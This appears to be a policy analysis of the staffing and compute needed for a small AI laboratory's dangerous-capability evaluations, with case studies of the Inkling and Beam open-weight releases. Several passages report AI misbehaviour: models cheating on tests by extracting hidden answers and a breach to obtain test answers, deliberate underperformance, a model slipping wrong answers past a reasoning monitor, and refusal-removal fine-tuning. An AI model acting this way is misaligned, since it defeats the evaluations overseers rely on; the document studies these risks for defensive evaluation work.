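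Some tools reduce the number of runs, though they help least when successes are rare. AISI's *Optimal stopping* describes free software that ends a test once the estimate is precise enough or has stopped changing. In trials on public benchmarks, it cut the planned runs by 57% to 97%. But it is designed to require more data when the estimated success rate is below 1%, because a single rare success may be what the evaluator is looking for. The laboratory could use it to save money on ordinary tasks and spend the savings on the few tasks that would be essential to an attack.

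### Training a model to show its worst case

Users can retrain an open-weight model, so its developer can estimate the worst case by retraining it first, a method called adversarial or worst-case fine-tuning.

The first step is to remove the model's refusals, which is fairly cheap. Crosley reports that an Anthropic team with no experience of the task did this to GLM-5.3 with about 2,200 GPU-hours, worth roughly $4,400. Anthropic estimated an experienced team could do it for $1,200. The next step, training the model to be better at the dangerous task itself, takes much more work. The developer needs suitable practice problems and a reliable way to mark the answers. Hacking exercises can supply both fairly easily, but biology again needs specialists. The developer then has to test each retrained version.

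OpenAI used this method before releasing gpt-oss, its 2025 open-weight models, to test whether a malicious actor could fine-tune them to reach its "High" capability level in areas such as biology and hacking. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the training as resource-intensive and says it required infrastructure and expertise that few organisations outside major AI laboratories have. OpenAI spent several weeks sharing its methods and results with outsiders instead of asking them to repeat the work, and it changed the final training process in response to their recommendations.

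A hundred-person laboratory may be better equipped than an outside tester to find out how dangerous its model can be made, because it already has the chips, the training software and engineers who know the model. The difficulty is that these engineers need to try as hard to make the model dangerous as a funded attacker would. As a rough estimate, this might take two engineers six weeks, with help from specialists in each subject.

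Even a thorough attempt can't establish a permanent worst case, because people who already have the weights can apply training methods invented after the release. A company that hosts its model can use the same method to estimate what would happen if someone stole the weights. For ordinary misuse, it needs to test only the kinds of fine-tuning it offers customers, and it can withdraw that service if a problem appears.

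### Whether compute or staff runs out first

The following estimate uses the numbers of runs assumed for the cyber and autonomy programmes. It prices agent runs at $0.85 per million tokens and GPU-hours at $2.50 each. The amounts for biology questions and fine-tuning are also assumptions.

| Work | Amount | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges and recent vulnerabilities | 700 runs of 50 million tokens | $29,750 |
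| Cyber ranges | 30 runs of 100 million tokens | $2,550 |
| Autonomy tasks | 1,000 runs of 50 million tokens | $42,500 |
| Four research tasks | 24 runs at $282 | $6,768 |
| Two tests from unpublished research | 6,000 GPU-hours | $15,000 |
| Biology questions | 6,000 answers of 20,000 tokens, at $25 per million | $3,000 |
| Ruling out five critical tasks | 300 runs of 100 million tokens | $25,500 |
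| Worst-case fine-tuning | 100,000 GPU-hours | $250,000 |
| Repeating the cyber and autonomy runs on three retrained versions | 5,190 runs | $224,400 |

The round costs about $125,000 without fine-tuning and about $600,000 with it. The larger figure is what Reflection pays for three hours under its main chip contract. Even if the estimate were ten times too low, the computing would cost less than a day and a half of payments under that contract.

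Staffing limits a well-funded laboratory of one hundred people more than compute does. A range attempt costs $85 to run, but three hours of reading costs $357 at $119 an hour, and the reader has to know enough to recognize a broken test. Similarly, Crosley reports that AISI's search for flaws in its own research platform used less than £1,000 worth of tokens, but the institute needed its most experienced engineers to pick out the important findings.

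Compute could become the limit for a laboratory without a large chip contract. If the laboratory spends $5 million a year on computing, a $600,000 evaluation round would take 12% of that, and staff might be tempted to lower the token limits or skip the fine-tuning. Longer tasks will also raise the cost. At $850 for a billion-token run, 299 clean attempts at a single week-long task would cost about $254,000, not including the cost of reading the transcripts.

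## How many people the whole programme takes

The biological, cyber and autonomy estimates add up to 131 person-weeks of in-house work for a laboratory's first round, plus 38 bought from outside. Each later round takes 56 in-house. By these estimates, five safety employees with 230 person-weeks a year between them could finish a first and a second round in a year, with 43 person-weeks left for their other work. But organisations whose main work is testing models employ far more than five people. Some of the extra staff do work that a single laboratory doesn't need, and others do work that the per-round estimates leave out.

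### What existing evaluators employ

METR had 35 people in August 2026, according to *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), the Chinese financial site 金融界's account of a Business Insider report. By late November, METR's website listed 25 technical and seven operations staff, besides its leadership and policy staff. METR focuses on whether developers might lose control of their AI agents, so it doesn't need a team of virologists. But it assesses models from several companies, investigates incidents and studies whether anyone would notice an agent misbehaving.

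The November capability update by Kinniment and colleagues lists 11 contributors. If each spent two months on it, the update took about 95 person-weeks, more than three times the estimate for a small laboratory's first autonomy round. That ratio is plausible because METR measured several models and added new tasks.

SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is far too small to check a company with thousands of employees, and doubts that more than a tiny fraction of its staff work directly on model evaluations. The 11 names suggest the fraction is closer to a third, although some of those people probably divide their time. Gyges's argument about METR's total size is stronger, because Anthropic had proposed giving outside evaluators such as METR ongoing, employee-like access to check its training and safety practices. That is a much bigger job than testing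 finished models for a few dangerous abilities.

The UK's AISI has more than 100 technical staff, as well as policy, operations and strategy teams. In 2024 its work already covered the three subjects a small laboratory would test, plus the effects of AI on individuals and society and the strength of companies' safeguards. It also advises a government and builds free software for other evaluators. In October 2026, the UK promised the institute another £120 million ($161 million), according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

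OpenAI and Anthropic have preparedness teams that report on these risks to their chief executives. The size of these teams would understate the labour involved, because both companies also buy much of their biological testing from outside.

### What the CAISI cost model implies

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, has produced the most detailed public costing of an evaluation body. After the release of Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 in 2026, it estimated the resources CAISI would need to carry out all its tasks under the US government's AI plan. IFP interviewed members of leading evaluation organisations and compared its figures with staffing at similar bodies.

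IFP prices one technical post at about $350,000 a year. It starts from a salary of $195,200 and multiplies by 1.8 to cover the agency's other internal costs. It then adds 10% for further overhead, and on top of that sum another 10% for contracts and grants and 8% for computing. Each post therefore adds about $454,000 to the total budget:

$$350{,}000 \times 1.10 \times 1.18 \approx 454{,}000$$

IFP applies the same rate to every employee, so dividing a budget by that rate gives a rough headcount. A limited CAISI, at $26 million a year, would have about 57 people, and a fully equipped one, at $84 million, would have about 185. CAISI's actual budget of roughly $15 million would support about 33. Computing accounts for less than 7% of the total, which fits the finding that a small laboratory will run short of staff before chips.

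IFP allots $24.6 million of the $84 million to developing evaluations and standards, and $13.7 million to running evaluations and monitoring the field. The combined $38.3 million would fund about 109 posts at $350,000 each, before support staff and overhead.

A laboratory testing only its own models needs far fewer than 109 people. The 109 posts include people who write standards for secure data centres and incident response, track how other countries use AI, and help the intelligence agencies decide what to collect. CAISI would also test American and foreign models from many developers, and look for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours planted in a model. IFP regards finding backdoors as an open research problem that could absorb many more staff. A laboratory knows its own training process and can skip most of this work.

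A laboratory can't estimate its own staffing by dividing the 109 posts by the number of developers CAISI would cover, because the one-off work of building tests stays the same however many developers there are. The figure also leaves out some of the scarcest specialists, because IFP expects CAISI to develop its biological, chemical and nuclear tests with agencies such as the Department of Energy. A private company has to hire those specialists or pay for their time.

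A developer near the frontier always needs staff to build tests. IFP assumes that tests, once built, can run for many years before they need major updates, so that staff can move from building them to running them. This looks too optimistic for such a developer, because METR's task set and AISI's Zero Energy range both lasted far less time against leading models.

### A formula for one laboratory

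The number of people a laboratory needs depends on how much it builds and how often it tests:

$$N = \frac{B + r\,p}{46}$$

Here *B* is the number of person-weeks a year spent building and maintaining tests, *r* is the number of testing rounds a year, *p* is the number of person-weeks each round takes, and 46 is the number of weeks one person works in a year. With *B* at 300 and four rounds of 40 person-weeks each, the programme needs 460 / 46, or 10 people. With eight rounds, it needs 620 / 46, or 13 to 14 people.

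A leading developer could easily use 300 person-weeks of building. Two cyber ranges as hard as Zero Energy would take about 180 person-weeks, thirty new week-long autonomy tasks would take 60, and two new sets of biology questions would take 44, leaving 16 for repairs. Eight rounds a year is also realistic at the frontier. In 2026 OpenAI went from GPT-5.4 through GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, and a careful developer also tests versions that are still in training.

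The domain estimates give 48 person-weeks for a full round once the tests exist, so a figure of 40 assumes a practised team. A laboratory that publishes its weights should add about 12 person-weeks for worst-case fine-tuning. The table varies the inputs on that basis, and its figures are estimates of in-house staff only.

| Laboratory | *B* | *r* | *p* | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well behind the frontier, hosts its model | 83 | 2 | 48 | 3.9 |
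| Well behind the frontier, publishes its weights | 83 | 2 | 60 | 4.4 |
| Keeps pace with the leading open models, publishes its weights | 150 | 3 | 60 | 7.2 |
| Practised team with a large building programme | 300 | 4 | 40 | 10.0 |
| The same team with twice as many rounds | 300 | 8 | 40 | 13.5 |
| At the frontier | 300 | 8 | 80 | 20.4 |

The 83 person-weeks in the first two rows are the one-off work from the three domain estimates, so these rows describe a laboratory's first year. That year has two rounds, one for the release and one for the retest due within six months under METR's template. The 150 person-weeks in the third row would cover one hard cyber range, 20 week-long autonomy tasks and some repairs. The frontier laboratory needs 80 person-weeks per round because it has more to rule out. Reading 299 failed attempts at a single critical task takes 22 person-weeks, and the estimate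 includes another 10 for following up odd results.

Over most of this range, building tests takes more labour than running them. With *B* at 300 and *p* at 40, running them takes more only once a laboratory reaches eight rounds a year. A laboratory that built tests at that rate would need more than seven people even if it released only one model a year. If somebody else supplied and maintained all its tests, it could run four rounds a year with three or four people. Laboratories would therefore save more labour by sharing tests than by releasing models less often.

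None of the rows includes the people who provide human baselines. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that two human attempts at each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours of specialist work and easily cost over $1 million. That is 80 person-weeks, assuming no attempts fail. If the laboratory used its own staff, it would need nearly two more people. Their times would also be misleading on any task drawn from code they already knew.

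A laboratory can reduce the work by giving only some models a full round. In 2024 AISI described three tiers of testing. It began with automated tests, added manual work if those suggested a relevant jump in ability, and kept full expert red-teaming and studies with human participants for large jumps or worrying findings. If six of the eight rounds are light ones of 10 person-weeks and two are full ones of 48, the rounds take 156 person-weeks instead of 320, and the team falls from 13 or 14 people to 10. However, a light round could miss a dangerous capability that a full one would have found. AISI called the reliability of the lower tiers an open scientific question, so a laboratory that depends on them should occasionally give a full round to a model that passed the light one.

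### From person-weeks to posts

The formula spreads the work evenly over the year, but releases are not evenly spaced. A round of 48 person-weeks takes four people 12 weeks and ten people almost five. A laboratory with four evaluators must therefore either start testing about three months before the planned release, while its engineers are still changing the model, or delay releasing the finished model. More people would not shorten every part of the round, because a network specialist can't grade a virology plan.

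It also counts all 46 weeks as evaluation time, but evaluators have meetings, train new colleagues and answer questions from the rest of the company. If that takes a fifth of their time, the laboratory needs a quarter more people, which raises the second row of the table from 4.4 to 5.5 and the team of 10 to 12 or 13. IFP assumes one support post for every six to ten technical ones. A small company can probably get that help from its existing office staff.

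A reasonable division of posts looks like this.

| Role | Team of five | Team of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Lead, responsible for threat models, warning lines and written findings | 1 | 1 |
| Biosecurity specialist | 1 | 2 |
| Specialist in attacking networks | 1 | 2 |
| Engineer for the test environment and its isolation | 1 | 2 |
| Engineer for elicitation, fine-tuning and autonomy tasks | 1 | 2 |
| Statistician for study design and human baselines | 0 | 1 |

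The team of five can evaluate a model well behind the frontier if it borrows most of its tests and the lead knows some statistics. It has no spare capacity, so if the biosecurity specialist resigns two months before a release, the biological testing stops, and the company has to pay outsiders to do the work at short notice or wait. The team of ten can lose somebody and still finish, and it has a second person in each subject who can check the first one's conclusions.

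Five evaluators would take up the hypothetical laboratory's entire safety staff, leaving nobody to train its model to refuse harmful requests. A founder could assign ten people, a tenth of the company, to evaluation, but that would be a different kind of company from one that puts 65 of its 100 people on building models.

### Finding the people

A well-funded laboratory could afford the salaries. METR offers up to $503,000 a year, according to 金融界. Ten people at that rate would cost about $5 million a year, roughly the price of one day of Reflection AI's main chip contract.

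Qualified evaluators are scarce. Beth Barnes, who left OpenAI in 2022 and founded METR, told Business Insider that she would like to make the team many times larger and can raise the money, but can't find enough suitable staff. Neev Parikh, a METR researcher, said the shortage already limits how many questions the organisation can study. METR is probably the best-known employer in the field and promises on its *Careers* page base salaries competitive with those of top AI laboratories, so a little-known company hiring its first evaluator should expect more trouble.

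Governments compete for the same people but offer lower salaries. The salary in IFP's model is about 39% of METR's maximum, and IFP says CAISI would have to pay senior researchers more than the normal federal cap allows. Some of the UK's extra £120 million will probably go to hiring too. If ten small laboratories each wanted ten evaluators, together they would need about as many people as AISI's entire technical staff.

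Chris Painter, METR's president, said that METR's pay is close to that of AI companies but doesn't include shares. A start-up laboratory can offer shares, which may well attract a good candidate but also give the evaluator a financial stake in releasing the model on time. Higher salaries or bonuses not tied to releases would avoid some of this problem, and the cost would be very small for a company with Reflection's budget.

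Choosing between candidates is hard for a company with no evaluators. METR's hiring process can include a coding test, take-home work, interviews and a trial of about two days in person, and the people marking that work know what a good evaluation looks like. A chief technology officer who has never run an evaluation could easily hire a strong programmer who builds tests that measure the wrong thing. Paying an experienced outside evaluator to set and mark the company's hiring tests would cost far less than a bad first hire.

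In the team of ten, the four engineers and possibly the statistician could come from the laboratory's own staff, which would take about 8% of the people building models. The laboratory would then have to recruit two biosecurity specialists, two network specialists and a lead from outside. Painter expects the field to grow quickly once there are common industry rules or clear regulation, partly because more employees of AI companies would then be willing to move into it. That may help a laboratory hiring in 2028, but one with a release next spring has to recruit from the people available now.

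### How far AI agents shrink the number

Much of the work in an evaluation is programming, and AI agents now do a large share of the programming at leading companies. OpenAI's figures are the best evidence of how much work agents might save. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that in October 2026, agents working without help completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

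Researchers choose which tasks to hand over, and OpenAI acknowledges that the mix changed between March and October. Some of the improvement may therefore come from better choices about what to delegate. An earlier set of OpenAI figures, which The Rundown AI covered in September, left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. In that set, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed a person to step in.

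A success rate doesn't translate directly into saved labour, because somebody has to check the result and redo the work when it is wrong. Suppose a share *s* of the team's work is suitable for agents, an agent succeeds with probability *q*, and checking takes a fraction *c* of the time the task would have taken a person. The team then needs

$$N' = N\,[1 - s\,(q - c)]$$

If agents attempt 60% of the work and checking takes 15% of the original time, a success rate of 46% reduces a team of 10 to about 8.1 people, and a rate of 35% reduces it to 8.8. Agents save nothing when checking takes a share of the original time equal to their success rate. The formula leaves out any value in a failed attempt, so it probably understates the saving somewhat.

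OpenAI's staff seem to value agents more highly than that. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to have frontier agents for three months. Taken literally, that would reduce a team of ten to six. But the question was hypothetical, the respondents were researchers who use some of the best agents in the world, and interviewees at the same company complained about agents' research judgement and about "AI slop". The domain estimates also already include some of the saving, because they assume that software picks out the transcripts people read. Planning for eight people instead of ten seems about right in late 2026, and the number may fall quickly if success rates keep rising.

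How much work coding agents save varies by task. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives an estimated success rate of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. Watching a long hacking test resembles monitoring a training run, so an agent could take most of the night watch if it can wake an engineer and an automatic cut-off works without it. Setting up a network of 20 machines with realistic defences is probably closer to the coding task.

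Agents also cost money. OpenAI put the median researcher's use at $2,400 a day at list prices. Over 230 working days, that is $552,000, more than METR's top salary. A laboratory running its own model on its own chips would pay less, but that model is likely to be worse than OpenAI's. If it uses a rival's model, it may have to send dangerous material to that rival, whose safeguards may block it.

Better agents also make more work for evaluators. The models being tested improve along with the ones that help test them, so the tasks and transcripts become longer. A laboratory that frees up two people this year may need them next year to build harder tests.

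### Judgements that people have to keep

Using the model under test for any part of this work that decides the result would be a mistake, though it is often the one a laboratory would most like to use because it is the strongest it has. A model that deliberately fails a test might also ignore the signs of deliberate failure when it reads the transcripts, and another model trained on much the same data could have the same fault. An older model that the laboratory has already examined, or an open model from another developer, is safer.

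Even a trustworthy AI reviewer needs human checks. METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) reports that an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning caught many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. METR also sent OpenAI a checklist of questions, and the answers made METR more confident that the results weren't misleading. Reviewing a model's reasoning works only while that reasoning is honest. When told to escape detection, GPT-6 Astra got most of its deliberately wrong answers past a monitor that read its reasoning.

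As a safeguard, a person can read a random sample of the transcripts that the AI reader cleared, as well as the ones it flagged. If the person reads 60 randomly chosen cleared transcripts and finds none that should have been flagged, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all the cleared transcripts should have been. At 15 minutes each, reading the 60 takes only 15 hours. The person has to be able to notice what the software missed, so this is again a job for a specialist.

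Other judgements have no answer key. Somebody must decide which routes to harm to test, where to set the warning line, and whether a failure came from the model or from a faulty test. Models are still weak at these judgements. METR found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and Newsroom America reports that it also found models worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Grading an open-ended attack plan takes similar judgement, with much more at stake.

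Evaluators have to interpret test results as well as score them. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and told OpenAI before the model's release that it had cheated repeatedly on complex tasks, for example by extracting hidden source code to find the right answers. In July, Sol was involved in the breach of Hugging Face, which OpenAI's models carried out to get the answers to a test. An evaluator who treated the June results purely as a scoring problem would have discarded the runs with cheating, corrected the average and missed the warning about how the model might behave.

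OpenAI has some of the most capable agents anywhere, but its *Research acceleration* (September 2026) says that people still set its research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to "scale, pause, or deploy systems". In an evaluation team, that work falls to the lead and the subject specialists, who are also the hardest to hire. Agents mostly replace engineering time, so a team of ten might need two fewer engineers. A team of five would hardly shrink, because it has only one person for each kind of judgement.

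## What small laboratories have done in practice

Two young companies released large open-weight models in 2026 with far less published evidence than the programme above would produce. Thinking Machines Lab, founded in 2025 by OpenAI's former chief technology officer, Mira Murati, released Inkling in July, and Reflection AI released Beam in October. Both argued that their models added little to the risk from models that anyone could already download. This claim is more limited than saying a model is below a fixed threshold, and testing it takes fewer people.

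### How Thinking Machines tested Inkling

Inkling has 975 billion parameters and accepts text, images and audio. The company published its weights on July 15 and those of Inkling-Small, a 276-billion-parameter version, on July 30. Neither model card gives the company's headcount, so the case shows what a start-up chose to test but not how many people the testing took.

The fullest account is Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, an essay published after both releases. The company asked whether releasing the weights would "add material incremental risk" beyond that posed by existing open models. It ran its own tests, gave four outside organisations early access, and retrained the models to look for hidden abilities.

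Thinking Machines' internal tests had three parts. The first tested what the models knew about hacking and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and whether they could apply it in realistic settings. The second tried harmful requests in conversation and in tasks where the models could use tools. The third paired harmful prompts with harmless ones that looked similar, in 17 languages and in text, images and audio. The company reports that the results in all three were in line with those of other open-weight models.

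The outside organisations had separate assignments.

| Organisation | What Thinking Machines asked it to test |
|---|---|
| Scale AI | General misuse that breaks the company's rules for the model |
| Handshake AI | Conversations with vulnerable users about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders, and child safety |
| FAR.AI | Help with hacking and with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |
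| Apollo Research | Scheming, sabotage, and whether the model notices that it is in a test |

Only FAR.AI tested biological and cyber abilities, which are the main focus of dangerous-capability evaluations. Apollo's work is relevant to loss of control. Scale and Handshake tested how the model behaves with its safety training in place, which matters to ordinary users but shows little about what someone could do with a retrained copy.

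Thinking Machines gives one joint finding for all four testing organisations. They found no abilities that would meaningfully increase real-world risk beyond that from existing open models or, "where relevant", did not find the safeguards meaningfully weaker. The "or" makes it unclear whether FAR.AI reached a conclusion about what Inkling can do, how well it refuses, or both. The essay also omits how long each organisation had and how many people it used.

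For the retraining study, the company fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests, then repeated its weapons and hacking tests. These versions provided no new uplift and remained comparable to existing open models. The company published no scores and did not say how much training it did or which models it used for comparison. As the essay describes it, the training taught the models to stop refusing but not to get better at biology or hacking. OpenAI had also tried training for those skills, which is harder, before it released gpt-oss. Thinking Machines was well placed to do the same, since it sells a fine-tuning service called Tinker.

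### What the model card leaves out

Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) contains three safety scores, which all measure refusals and are useful mainly to a business choosing a chatbot. On one of the tests, FORTRESS, Inkling scored 78.0% on adversarial requests, compared with 71.3% for GLM-5.2 and 36.0% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, both Chinese open models.

The card has no scores for biology, hacking or autonomy, no capability thresholds, and no names of outside testers. Willison (2026), in *Inkling*, called it much shorter than the cards US laboratories usually publish. By contrast, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), Anthropic described how it set up its biology tests and drew out the model's abilities, gave human or AI baselines, and stated numerical thresholds.

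Thinking Machines' *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) repeats Inkling's safety section almost word for word. But more people can run the smaller model privately, because in its most compressed form it needs one Nvidia B300 chip, while Inkling needs four. It also scores slightly higher than Inkling on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, with 80.2% against 77.6%. The company says it considered whether easier access would make harmful abilities easier to use, but it published no separate analysis for the smaller model.

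### Inkling against the five checks

Thinking Machines did fairly well on coverage. Besides weapons and hacking, it tested Inkling for deception and sabotage. It also compared the model's skill as an agent with that of public frontier models and found it materially weaker. The company doesn't mention a test of AI research ability, but that is a minor gap because Inkling scored 63.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work on which GPT-5.6 Sol scored 89.5%.

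The elicitation was adequate to estimate how much help someone could get from the model by removing its refusals, but probably not how much a funded group could get by training it on a dangerous subject.

Without scores, nobody outside the company can judge exclusion. "In line with" other models could mean almost identical or merely not obviously different. If two models each solve a share *p* of *n* separately drawn tasks, the 95% margin of error on the difference between them is roughly

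$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 40 tasks and a success rate of 60%, the margin of error on the difference between two models is 21 percentage points, so a test of that size could easily miss a large difference. Reducing the margin to five points would take about 740 tasks. Running both models on the same tasks also narrows it, but readers still can't tell how large a difference the comparison could have detected unless the company publishes the number of tasks.

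Inkling meets the timing criterion because it was tested before release, and the company held back Inkling-Small until testing was complete. However, the company published its detailed explanation only after both sets of weights were public, so outsiders could not challenge it in time to affect the release decision.

Thinking Machines gave four outside organisations early access, which was a serious effort at independence for a first model. But it summarised their findings itself and didn't say who had the authority to stop the release.

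The decision was probably still right. GLM-5.2 was already available and well ahead of Inkling on general tests. It scored 82.7% on Terminal-Bench, and 40.1% on the text questions in Humanity's Last Exam against Inkling's 29.7%. An attacker choosing between them would have had little reason to pick Inkling for text. The case is less clear for audio. Inkling scored 56.6% on one audio test, while MiMo V2.5, the only open model from another developer with a published score in either card, scored 30.4%. A novice at a laboratory bench might well prefer talking to typing, and the company reports no measurement of how much that would help.

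### Reflection AI and Beam

Reflection AI had about 60 employees in October 2025. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, estimates that Reflection had about 230 by July 2026. By that estimate, it was more than twice the size of the hypothetical laboratory when it released Beam's weights on October 16, and at a steady rate of growth it would have passed one hundred employees early in 2026. If five in every hundred employees worked on safety, as assumed earlier, it would have had 11 or 12 safety staff at the time of the release.

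Under its Open Safety Framework, Reflection AI rated Beam "Limited" in all four categories it assesses: biological weapons, chemical weapons, loss of control and offensive hacking. The rating means the model does not materially shift the balance between attackers and defenders, and does not materially expand the threats compared with similar open-weight models. Because the rating is based partly on marginal risk, new models can become more dangerous and still be rated "Limited" as other open models become more dangerous too.

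Reflection AI's *Member of Technical Staff*, a job advertisement for a safety lead, puts one person in charge of red-teaming and automated safety tests. The lead also works with the alignment team to turn findings into safeguards, and checks that every release meets the company's risk thresholds before it ships. Giving one person all of this work can save a small company time, but the lead would then be judging tests they designed and safeguards they helped build, with a release date approaching. Reflection could reduce this conflict of interest by giving someone else the final check.

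Reflection's schedule left little time to deal with a worrying test result. The company previewed Beam on October 5, while final red-teaming was still under way, and said that the weights would follow that month (Constantin, 2026, *Reflection’s first open-weight model, Beam, aims at China’s GLM-5.2*). It released them 11 days later. By the Frontier Model Forum's timings, a worrying result in the second week of October could have forced Reflection to miss its announced month or release the weights without resolving the concern.

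*Reflection's Beam trails top open models on coding tests* (Pogorelec, 2026) says that Reflection planned to publish its safety results in a technical report alongside the weights. The technical report is dated November. If it was first published then, outsiders saw the results only after the release had become irreversible. Reflection also planned to open-source the safety tests it had built, which could help other small laboratories a great deal.

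Pogorelec reports that Beam's scores were still rising when its four weeks of reinforcement learning ended. (In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and the developer's software rewards good results.) Someone who continued the training might therefore get a more capable model. Few attackers could match the original run, which used 10,500 chips for four weeks, or about 7 million GPU-hours. But the 100,000 GPU-hours estimated earlier for worst-case fine-tuning are only 1.4% of that, so Reflection could easily do that much training to measure how quickly further practice on dangerous tasks raises Beam's scores.

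A laboratory also has to decide which skills to test. Beam got better at browsing the web during a phase of training that included no browsing tasks. Given web access, it also began to consult other AI models. A laboratory therefore can't assume that a model lacks a dangerous skill just because nobody trained it in that skill. The laboratory should also test the model with and without access to other models, because an attacker can combine several.

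Reflection had the equipment for such tests. Marshall reports that it ran about 1.3 billion sandboxes, or isolated environments, for training Beam and for evaluations and experiments. A thousand evaluation runs would be a tiny fraction of that total.

In November, Reflection gave vetted security teams access to Laser, a tool that lets AI agents search for and confirm weaknesses in computer systems on their own. Dynamic Business' *Reflection AI launches autonomous penetration testing tool* describes it as restricted to defensive use. Beam's weights have no such restriction, and an outsider could build a similar tool around them. If Laser uses Beam, Reflection should repeat Beam's hacking tests with Laser, because a better tool may reveal abilities that the October tests missed.

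### Policies are easier to publish than results

Other small developers have published safety policies. METR surveyed twelve companies' policies, including those of two start-ups, Magic and Cohere, and of much larger companies such as Naver and G42. A few people can write a policy in weeks. It commits the company to certain tests, but outsiders can judge those tests only if the company also publishes its methods and scores.

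Large companies have some of the same weaknesses. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that even the fuller frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear authority over decisions. A start-up that copied its framework from one of them could easily copy those gaps.

For gpt-oss, however, OpenAI tested the larger of the two models against its own warning thresholds for biology and chemistry, hacking and AI self-improvement, and confirmed that the standard version did not reach "High" in any of these areas. Neither Thinking Machines nor Reflection has described a comparison of this kind. Because the thresholds are fixed, the result does not depend on what rivals have released. A small laboratory could use a larger company's published thresholds in the same way, at least where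 it can get the tests.

The developers of the comparison models have often published less. Z.ai, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and DeepSeek make the leading Chinese open models, but none was among the twelve developers in METR's 2025 survey. Ubicloud, a cloud computing company, tested three open-weight models against Claude Opus 4.8 and wrote that, to its knowledge, nobody had publicly evaluated their safety before. It found that a model might refuse a request in its visible answer but include the forbidden content in its written reasoning. Standard tests that grade only the visible answer count this as a pass.

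### Why adding little is easier to show

Thinking Machines' version of the marginal risk argument has four premises: Inkling is no better at dangerous tasks than models people can already download; it does not make dangerous abilities meaningfully easier to obtain; removing its refusals does not reveal much more ability; and defenders already have to cope with models at least as strong. If all four are true, withholding Inkling would deprive legitimate users of a useful model while barely hindering attackers.

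This argument doesn't require the older model to be safe. Even if GLM-5.2 could help an amateur build a weapon, a second model with the same abilities might add very little danger. A laboratory can therefore make the argument without determining how capable a model must be to be dangerous, which neither OpenAI nor Anthropic managed to determine for biology in September 2026.

Comparing a model only with existing ones also saves work, because the laboratory could leave out the cyber ranges, the tasks built from recent vulnerabilities, the research tasks, the expert red-teaming and the planning exercise. By the domain estimates, that would remove 43 of the 131 in-house person-weeks in the first round and 34 of the 38 bought from outside. If nobody has published usable results for the comparison model, though, the laboratory has to test that model as well. Repeating the elicitation, runs and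 transcript reading would add up to 28 person-weeks, reducing the total saving from 77 to 49.

### Where the comparison can go wrong

The comparison is misleading if the laboratory underestimates its own model or overestimates the older one. If it tests its own model with a quick scaffold but takes the older model's score from a developer that spent weeks tuning its setup, its own model will look weaker than it is. Training on the test questions can also inflate the older model's score. The laboratory should test both models itself, with the same tools, token budget and retraining. It should include recent tasks that neither model has seen, some of them hard enough that the older model often fails.

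Independent data could save a small laboratory part of this work. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has reports on 78 models, and its test questions are kept private. For chemical and biological misuse, the tracker measures how well the safeguards of 54 models withstand attack. These measurements help a company that hosts its model much more than one that publishes the weights.

The choice of comparison model can also decide the result. Pogorelec reports that Beam scored 80.1% on Terminal-Bench, compared with 81.0% for GLM-5.2 and 90.6% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Beam looks like a large advance on Inkling, which scored 63.8% in July, but not on GLM-5.2. The relevant comparison is with the most dangerous model an attacker can download. That model may differ by subject, so a laboratory might need one comparison model for biology and another for hacking.

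Even an equally good model can give an attacker something new. Suppose an existing model can do 60% of the tasks in an attack plan, and a new model can also do 60%. If their successes are independent, an attacker with both can do

$$1-(1-0.6)^2 = 84\%$$

of the tasks. If they succeed on exactly the same tasks, the second model adds nothing. Real models probably fall somewhere in between, especially when one has learned from another. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that the last phase of Inkling's training used data generated by existing open models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Average scores can't show how much two models overlap. A laboratory should instead list every dangerous task that its model completes and no available model does, and have a specialist examine each one.

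A model can also add risk by being cheaper to run. Reflection says that Beam matches GLM-5.2 on reasoning tests with a quarter to a third of the computing, although Pogorelec notes that this figure is approximate and leaves out several costs. If an attack succeeds 1% of the time, 20 attempts give an 18% chance of at least one success. With a cheaper model, about the same money could buy 70 attempts, which give a 51% chance. Single runs are already cheap, so this probably matters only to attackers who make a great many attempts, but comparing success rates per attempt would miss the added risk.

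### When small steps add up

Each release also changes the baseline for the next one. Thinking Machines justified releasing Inkling by comparing it with other open models. Three months later, Inkling was itself among the models that Reflection used in its performance comparisons for Beam. If every new release may exceed the best available model by a fraction *g*, then after *n* releases the best model can exceed the original by a factor of

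$$(1+g)^n$$

Fifteen successive increases of 5% double the original level, though each might seem immaterial. Every laboratory could truthfully say its release added little, even if the last model in the series would have failed a comparison with the first.

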